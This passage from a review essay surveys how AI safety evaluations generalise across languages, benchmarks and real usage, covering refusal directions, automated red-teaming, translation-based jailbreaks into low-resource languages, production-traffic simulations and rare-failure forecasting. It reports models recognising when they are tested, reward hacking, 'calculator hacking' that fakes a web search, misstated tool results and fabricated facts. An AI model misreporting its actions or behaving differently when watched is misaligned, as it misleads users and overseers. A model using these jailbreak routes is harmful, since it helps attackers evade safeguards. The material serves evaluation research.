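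The team derived a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and scored every prompt by how far its activations lay along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts even in many cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

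If that is right, adjusting the threshold should help, and it did. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to decide when to strengthen the direction and when to remove it. Refusal of harmful prompts rose to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. A low threshold score explains many failures but not all, because in Qwen the method had flagged two-thirds of the harmful prompts that the model still answered, and had strengthened the direction for them.

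Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and style as well as in harm, so the direction might partly track those differences. This is less likely to be the main explanation because the classifiers built for Gemma, one of the models, also worked well on two other safety datasets. A model judge labelled the refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 examples. It more often mistook an answer for a refusal than a refusal for an answer.

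So these models share a representation of harm across languages, but an English-only test would still have badly underestimated how often they fail in low-resource languages. Larger and newer models may behave differently. Outsiders usually can't inspect those models' activations but can measure their responses. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models and includes tests in 18 languages.

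Results for a deployed product also depend on safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Even if a refusal direction worked in every language, these added protections might not.

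### Whether safety benchmarks agree

If one mechanism governs refusal, models that rank high on one refusal benchmark should rank high on others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this kind of agreement by running 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings and grouped the other 48 by what each was supposed to measure.

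Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. In the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues also predicted individual responses on pairs of benchmarks, using either one score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved predictions by 0.032 for safety pairs in the same group, compared with 0.012 for capability pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement for refusal benchmarks was 0.021, which is small enough that much of a model's behaviour could still be shared across them.

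That shared behaviour may be general caution. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. A model that declines anything that sounds dangerous will do well on every list of obviously harmful prompts, and probably on untested harms that also sound dangerous. It could still answer a dangerous request that looks innocent, such as a specialised science question whose danger only an expert would notice.

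Desai and colleagues also separated benchmarks scored by a model judge from all the others. A shared scoring method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge for every response and analysed one dataset at a time, so part of the dominant factor in their factor analysis could come from the scoring method.

A concept like bias may have several dimensions, so Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. They left out multi-turn conversations and prompts in non-Latin scripts, so their study can't settle whether safety carries over to Thai or Amharic. But it does show that a good result on one refusal benchmark doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

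### From tested harms to untested ones

Even a perfect factor analysis would leave a gap between the harms in the test and the harms outside it. A simple one-factor model makes this clear:

refusal of harm i by model j = λᵢ × Fⱼ + uᵢⱼ,

with every quantity measured from its average. Fⱼ is the model's overall safety, λᵢ is how strongly refusal of harm i depends on it, and uᵢⱼ is whatever is left over. Estimating λ for fraud requires responses to fraud prompts. For a harm that nobody has tested there are no responses, so its λ could be as high as fraud's or it could be zero. A dominant factor among the tested harms is compatible with both.

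If MultiJail's 18 harm categories were a random sample of all harms, and all 18 depended strongly on one factor, a nineteenth probably would too. Even then, the share of harms that do not depend on the factor could be as high as about 15% (the 95% upper limit). But Yu and colleagues' review of safety benchmarks found that dataset makers choose harms they already know about, and developers presumably train their models on many of the same ones. The shared factor may exist partly because the models were trained on those harms, in which case it would be least informative about harms that both developers and testers had overlooked.

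In a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Researchers could test the inference by withholding the results for one harm category and trying to predict them from the rest. Zhang and colleagues checked their predictions by withholding whole model families, whole languages and random individual results, but never a whole harm category. Their data are public, so someone else could run this test. Success would still be weak evidence about unforeseen harms, because the models' training had probably covered the withheld category. A better experiment would adapt the design of Krasnodębska and colleagues by training a model to refuse 13 of their 14 categories of crime and then measuring how often it refuses the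 fourteenth. Their starting models had already received safety training, so the experiment would ideally begin with a model that had never learned to refuse requests in any of the categories.

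## The cases for searching for the worst failures and for sampling real use

Security testers search for a model's worst failures because attackers don't pick their requests at random. A model can have a negligible average failure rate and still explain how to build a weapon to anyone who finds the right prompt, and these testers want to find that prompt before attackers do. They think critics and defenders of narrow tests are both asking the wrong question when they ask how well a fixed list of prompts represents some larger population. Other researchers object to fixed lists because hardly anyone types the prompts on them. They want to run the model on what people actually ask and count the failures.

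### Searching for the worst failure

A few attackers can cause most of a model's failures. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate rare failures, treats a model's users as a mostly benign fleet in which a fraction η are adversarial. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the failure rate per message is

(1 − η) × benign failure rate + η × adversarial failure rate.

Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, attackers get an unsafe response to 5% of their messages, and everyone else gets one once in a million messages. The overall rate of unsafe responses is about 51 per million messages, and attackers account for 50 of the 51. If attackers begin to succeed twice as often, the overall rate nearly doubles, even though the rate for everyone else stays the same.

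In automated red-teaming, a program searches for these failures. It sends the target model a prompt, and a judge model scores the response for harm. The program then alters the prompt and tries again, keeping changes that raise the score. Some programs are language models that rewrite their own earlier attempts. Others use the target model's internal calculations to decide what to change.

A search that rewards only harm may find one weakness and then produce hundreds of versions of it. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early method that also rewarded variety. It keeps a grid of prompts, sorted by, for example, kind of harm and style of prompt. The program takes a prompt from the grid, rewrites it to suit a chosen cell, and puts the new version there if a judge finds it more effective than the prompt already in that cell. If the cell is empty, even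 a mediocre prompt counts as progress.

Someone still has to choose the rows and columns, so even a search that seeks variety has a sampling frame. A grid with no row for election fraud will contain election-fraud prompts only by accident. The share of cells filled also isn't a failure rate. A full grid of 100 cells shows that 100 combinations of harm and style can produce a failure, but some of those prompts may resemble everyday requests while others may be ones nobody would make.

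A search can also miss failures by trying each prompt only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 openly harmful questions to five open models. With one response per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 responses per question, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. The lowest of the five models at 10,000 responses was Olmo-3-7B, at 17.9%.

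A model judge labelled these responses, and at this scale even rare labelling errors can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would have at least one flagged response even if the model never failed. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of Llama's result, because a judge with that error rate should have flagged responses to far more of Olmo's questions too. But judge error could account for part of these figures, and Angell and colleagues list it as a limitation.

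They also had another model paraphrase 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. A tester who used only the original would have seen no sign of the higher risk, which supports distrusting averages.

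Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search for failures can find some that are too rare to ever come up in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place or settling on a prompt that is only better than similar ones. The rule of three can't give an upper limit on the failure rate after an unsuccessful search, because the attempts were not random draws from the target population. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, add that a successful search doesn't give a failure rate either, because it shifts towards prompts that produce failures.

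Advocates of search can argue that a serious failure should be fixed even if no one knows how often it will happen. But a developer with more failures than it can fix has to decide which to fix first and whether to release the model at all. Knowing how often each failure will happen helps with both decisions.

### Sampling from real use

How often a failure happens depends on what people ask. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate for each kind of harm by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 80.6% of a benchmark's prompts about violence and extremism and 84.8% of its prompts for sexual content, so it failed more often on violence. But sexual content was more common in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with a prevalence of 5.93%, compared with 0.79% for violence. Multiplying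 gives about 9 unsafe responses per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.5 for violence. The paper prints different results for these two categories, which don't follow from its own formula and would reverse their order.

This method assumes that ordinary requests in a category get unsafe responses as often as the benchmark's prompts do. They probably get them far less often, since the benchmark's creators were trying to write harmful prompts. A developer can avoid the assumption by running a new model on real messages from its own logs.

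*Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post by OpenAI researchers, describes evaluations built from production traffic, which is real users' conversations with a product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed it in June 2026 with *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

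Model judges check the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and an automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is out, the team runs the same judges on real traffic to check the forecast, which few safety tests allow. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

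| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was excellent, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed a threefold rise. For fabricated facts, that assumption was much more accurate than the simulation. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The audit would still have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

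The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the team's main hypothesis. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate on 8 of these. But nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change, and selecting them afterwards picks out the cases where assuming no change does badly.

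The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, it correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the usual tests. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times. The team revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, though the shorter account describes them as preregistered.

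Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the sampling frame because it suggests that users' requests did not change much between these releases.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools could act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones when the second model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services.

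Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. WildChat's makers collected these in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old.

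The public data worked much less well for agent-related behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Around two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Prompts from real use also look less like tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low even if the prompts cover every subject in the right proportions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which this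 awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% from real conversations and 5.1% from simulated ones. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The conventional tests included competition mathematics and coding exercises, which few people would mistake for ordinary chat, so the comparison somewhat overstates how hard it is to write a realistic safety test.

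A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 26.8% of tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its instructions. They appeared in 1.2% of tests for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of its task, and in none of the mathematics and coding tests, so recognisable tests don't always prompt this reasoning.

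Real conversations probably seem more natural because they contain digressions and half-explained problems that a test writer would leave out. But this advantage helps least with the most serious failures. A developer who wants to know whether a model would sabotage a safety test will find few situations in ChatGPT logs where it could, and has to invent one.

### What usage logs leave out

Williams and colleagues could use conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding product), and traffic from software that calls the models directly. Each exclusion has a privacy or technical reason, but together they remove much of the target population for a claim about every user. People with something to hide, or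 with a medical problem they want to keep private, may be especially likely to opt out.

Logs also come from the previous product. If the new model can control a browser and the old one couldn't, the logs contain no requests that use the browser. Attackers will change their methods once they see how the new model responds.

Logs also underrepresent people whom the product serves badly, because some of them stop using it. In the earlier language example, the overall failure rate was 3%, mostly because of failures in languages other than English. If half of the people using those languages give up on the assistant, the failure rate in the logs falls to about 2.1%, although the model is no safer. If the developer mistakes this drop for progress, it has even less reason to fix the problem that drove those people away.

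The users who stay can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. The assistant relied on outdated sources and insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. This method will miss a failure if the user leaves without replying.

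### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each conversation, ten million conversations will produce ten failures on average, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. But a test on 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding none. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

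Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from smaller tests. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. This lets them distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if neither has failed yet. They then measure how the probability for the riskiest prompts rises as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend.

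The probability for the riskiest prompt can be written as 10⁻ᵏ. The method assumes that k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If k is 6 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 4 for the riskiest of 1,000, it should be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

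They tested this with model-written questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

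Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful response to a given prompt. They use importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then corrects for the change:

estimated probability = average of [H × P(response from original) / P(response from altered version)],

where H is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered version gives harmful responses 20% of the time, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate for the original is 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 responses, whereas 500 responses from the original model would usually contain no failures at all. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

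Later methods go further, though they have mostly been tested on small models. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version, measure the failure rate in blends where failures are common, and extend the trend back to the original. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in a failure.

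In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the smaller model and events rarer than one in ten million, about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true probability on average. They chose events whose true probability they could check independently, such as particular fragments of text appearing, so it is less clear how well the method would work for harmful actions by an agent.

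None of these methods corrects a bad sampling frame. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same population, so a forecast based on English prompts extrapolates the risk only for English prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts with several models and estimated how often each prompt population caused extremely long or repetitive responses. They found that the probabilities varied substantially with the population, and they warn against treating any of them as the rate in real use.

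## Does safety in English predict safety in other languages?

A developer could use English scores to predict which of two models will be safer in Swahili, or how often one model will fail in Swahili. In 2023, researchers found models that almost never failed in English but often failed in other languages. Some newer models are almost as safe in other languages as in English, and a few fail more often in English, but others still have the gap found in 2023. Whether English scores predict safety in other languages now depends on the model, the language and how researchers count failures.

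### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach ran the best-known early test, two years before Yong's survey of safety papers. They machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), translating the requests into low-resource languages raised the attack success rate from under 1% to 79%. Rates in the other languages were much lower.

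The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the low-resource languages, so it describes the risk from an attacker who can try several languages and overstates how often the model fails in any one of them. For example, if four languages each worked on 32% of the requests, independently of one another, the combined rate would also be 79%.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MultiJail dataset. According to Aziz and colleagues, it contains 315 unsafe English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine languages. Deng and colleagues tested the prompts alone and then with an added English instruction meant to defeat the model's safeguards. Prompts in low-resource languages produced harmful output about three times as often as those in high-resource languages. The gap also varied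 by subject, and ChatGPT had an unusually high rate of unsafe responses to questions about weapons in Bengali and about substance abuse in Thai.

XSafety, another dataset from 2023, has about 28,000 prompts across ten languages and 14 kinds of harm. The models tested on it also failed more often outside English.

Gaikwad compares the 79% for GPT-4 with the 9.3% that the laptop experiment found for Llama-3.1-8B, and considers the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the 9.3% is an average over five languages. If Gaikwad had counted a request as successful when it worked in any of the five, the rate would have been between 11% and 47%, depending on how often the same requests worked in several languages. The models and prompts also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. A better test would be to run the 2023 prompts on newer models.

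### MultiJail on newer models

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, ran that test in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They gave the MultiJail prompts to 13 models and collected 81,900 responses, or two per prompt in each of the ten languages from each model. The attack success rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The table gives each model's language gap, here the low-resource rate minus the high-resource rate.

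| Model | Language gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Mistral Large 3, EXAONE and Llama 3.1-8B account for the whole average gap. Without them, it would be −0.2 points. The gaps for the OpenAI and Anthropic models are all within one point of zero. The paper says the same of Google's models, but its figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

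The paper's significance tests are less convincing than these figures. The paper gives a p-value of 0.24 for the overall gap, but a chi-squared test that treated the responses as independent would give a far smaller one. It also marks Qwen 3's gap of 1.5 points as significant but not Llama 3.1-8B's gap of 17.4 points. The evidence that the gap has closed for most of these models is therefore the small size of their gaps.

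More than a fifth of all responses in high-resource languages were unsafe, so a small gap doesn't mean a model is safe. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train on its prompts or on similar ones. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, and a developer that has improved safety in those three may not have done so in smaller languages.

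*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers more recent models and compares their safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. The four-language score includes English, so Gemini's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

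When the English prompts are removed from the combined scores in this way, English and non-English scores correlate at 0.97 across the 14 models. An English test would have ranked these models almost perfectly, but it would have overestimated how safe some of them were in other languages. These models were fairly easy to rank, though, because their English scores ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. An English test might not distinguish so well between models of similar safety.

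### Models that fail most often in English

Zhang and colleagues, whose factor analysis supported a shared refusal mechanism, also used their 1.9 million MultiJail responses to separate the causes of failure. A high attack success rate in Swahili could come from an unsafe model, a difficult set of prompts, or something about Swahili. They adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Their equation for the probability that model configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

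P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼᴸ) − (βᵢ + γᴸ + τᵢᴸ)]).

The superscript L labels the language and is not an exponent. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability and maps 0 to 50%. The table defines the other terms and gives each an invented value for one model and one prompt.

| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θⱼ | The configuration's basic level of safety | 2 | 2 |
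| δⱼᴸ | Adjustment to its safety in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | −1 | −1 |
| γᴸ | Difficulty the language adds to every prompt | 0 | 0.2 |
| τᵢᴸ | Further difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe configurations | 1 | 1 |

In English, the difference between safety and difficulty is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the chance of a safe response is σ(3) = 95.3%. In Swahili, the difference is 1.7 − (−0.3) = 2, and the chance is σ(2) = 88.1%. The chance of an unsafe response rises from 4.7% in English to 11.9% in Swahili.

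The same one-unit loss would change another model's rate of unsafe responses by a very different amount. If θ were 0, the chance of an unsafe response would rise from 26.9% to 50%, a gap of 23 points. If θ were 5, it would rise from 0.2% to 0.7%, a gap of less than half a point. In all three cases, the odds of an unsafe response rise by a factor of 2.7. A very safe model can therefore have almost no gap in percentage points even if its safety training carries over no better than another model's.

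Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so the other languages are measured against it. They also had to separate γ, a language's general difficulty, from τ, the added difficulty of a particular prompt in that language, because adding one unit to γ has the same effect as adding one unit to τ for every prompt. To do this, they held τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that seemed to work most similarly across languages. They call this choice a heuristic, and it affects how the equation divides up the causes of failure but not the raw failure rates.

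Those raw rates were highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations. If all ten languages were equally unsafe, English would have the highest rate in about six configurations by chance. But most models appear four times, at different settings, so the configurations are not independent. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The DeepSeek configurations failed on only about 3% of prompts overall, so their higher rates in English are based on few failures. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

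Attacks on Grok succeeded more often in English than in Bengali, and the difference is too large to dismiss. Across Grok's 16 configurations, the attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the eight configurations that did not use reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok was failing to understand the low-resource prompts and found signs of this in only 2.2% of responses. Even with a correction for this, the success rate in English was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in every low-resource language.

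MultiJail's prompts might work best in English because English speakers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because they also found reversals on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations. MultiJail had 22 reversals too, but eight were in Grok configurations that did not reverse on XSafety, where eight GPT configurations reversed instead. Which models reverse therefore seems to depend partly on the prompts, though random variation could also account for some of the changes, since each XSafety prompt was tried only once.

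Nobody has found the mechanism, but the wording of attacks can affect which language appears safer. Lee and colleagues found that harm scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English on their own benchmark of elaborate attack prompts. When they reduced each prompt to a plain request, five open models complied about 6 points more often in Korean, while five closed models complied about 4.5 points less often. The team's red-teamers had refined the original wording on American models, and it probably lost some of its effect in translation. That loss can't explain much of Grok's reversal on MultiJail, where most prompts are already short and direct.

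### Evidence that large gaps remain

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models in English and 59 other languages. They used a language model to remove the harmful terms from each English request, translate the remaining template and insert harmful terms in the new language. They did this with 200 requests from HarmBench and, in 44 languages, with 500 from another dataset, WildGuardMix. The table gives attack success rates, with the translated columns averaged over languages.

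| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
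| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

On HarmBench, an English-only test would have put Olmo level with the safest models and Llama last, but in the other languages Olmo failed more than twice as often as Llama. The correlation between the English and translated rates, calculated from the table, is 0.34 on HarmBench and 0.59 on WildGuardMix. With only eight models, both figures are very uncertain, but they are much lower than the 0.97 from *AIR-BENCH Live*.

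Gemma was less safe in English than in the other languages on HarmBench but safer in English on WildGuardMix, so even the direction of one model's gap can depend on the dataset. Part of the gap may also come from rewording, because the English columns use the original requests while the translated columns use refilled templates.

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS had low rates in every language, which shows that open models can avoid a large gap. GPT-OSS achieved this partly by refusing many requests, including 31.8% of the harmless ones based on HarmBench, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5.

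*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) found much larger effects in ten widely deployed models and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests that a model answered safely in English, an average of 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model, drew an unsafe response after translation. The models may be older than the paper's October 2026 date suggests, because Welo Data (2025) announced what appears to be the same study in November 2025, with ten models, 79 languages and 210,000 model-prompt pairs. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

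### How the choice of languages affects the result

A study of one or two low-resource languages can't show how models behave in the rest. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 that Wang and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-7B complied with about three-quarters of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, but with at most 23.4% in any other language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether such a severe failure is peculiar to Yoruba or typical of low-resource languages. The choice of languages may partly explain why Migone's 78 gave a worse picture than MultiJail's three.

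The amount of available text is also an imperfect guide to which languages are risky. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and only 69.5% in Turkish, which is not usually classed as low-resource. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested longer conversations and found that most models failed almost as often in Afrikaans as in English. Swahili has about the same share as Afrikaans of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but its results were less like those in English. Afrikaans may behave more like English because it is closely related to Dutch, which has far more text.

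Migone found that the risk is concentrated in certain language families and that the pattern is broadly similar across models. That would help evaluators who can't test every language, because they could sample by family. But the families with the highest rates also tended to have the worst translations, which makes the pattern hard to interpret.

A model's safety can also get worse outside English without any rise in its attack success rate. The second model in the study of reasoning-guided translation refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the 11 other languages. A test that used only unsafe prompts would not have shown this increase.

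### Translation errors

A mistranslated prompt may no longer contain a harmful request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of agents, translated 296 HarmBench requests with OpenAI models and used a Gemini model to check whether each translation fully preserved the meaning and harmful intent. The Gemini model accepted 96.6% of the translations into Haitian Creole, 91.2% into Swahili, 88.5% into Lao and 74.0% into Igbo.

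Such errors can bias a result in either direction, depending on what counts as a failure. If a translation turns a dangerous request into an innocent one, the model will probably answer it harmlessly. A judge that checks for harmful content will label the response safe, which makes the model look safer in that language than it is, while a judge that checks only for refusals will count the response as a failure and make the model look less safe.

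Human translations can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters found notable problems in 106 (11%), including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. One translation changed a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming one. Badly translated prompts tended to receive more unsafe labels than expected from their English versions.

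But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the prompt-specific difficulty in the item response equation. Translation errors seem to produce a few extreme results rather than the general pattern. This is reassuring about MultiJail, but less so about tests that rely on machine translation into dozens of smaller languages. Migone reports that differences between models remained after every control for poor translation, but this does not show that the overall rates are accurate.

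Labelling can also go wrong. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that model judges often disagreed with human experts when governments jointly ran tests in ten languages.

### Responses that are safe because the model did not understand

A model can't give useful instructions for a request it doesn't understand. If it just repeats a question about making a weapon, a test will probably record the response as safe. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. More than half the prompts were new ones about Nigerian circumstances. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each response was harmful and, separately, whether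 it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The results come from a sample of 2,160 responses, or 120 for each model in each language.

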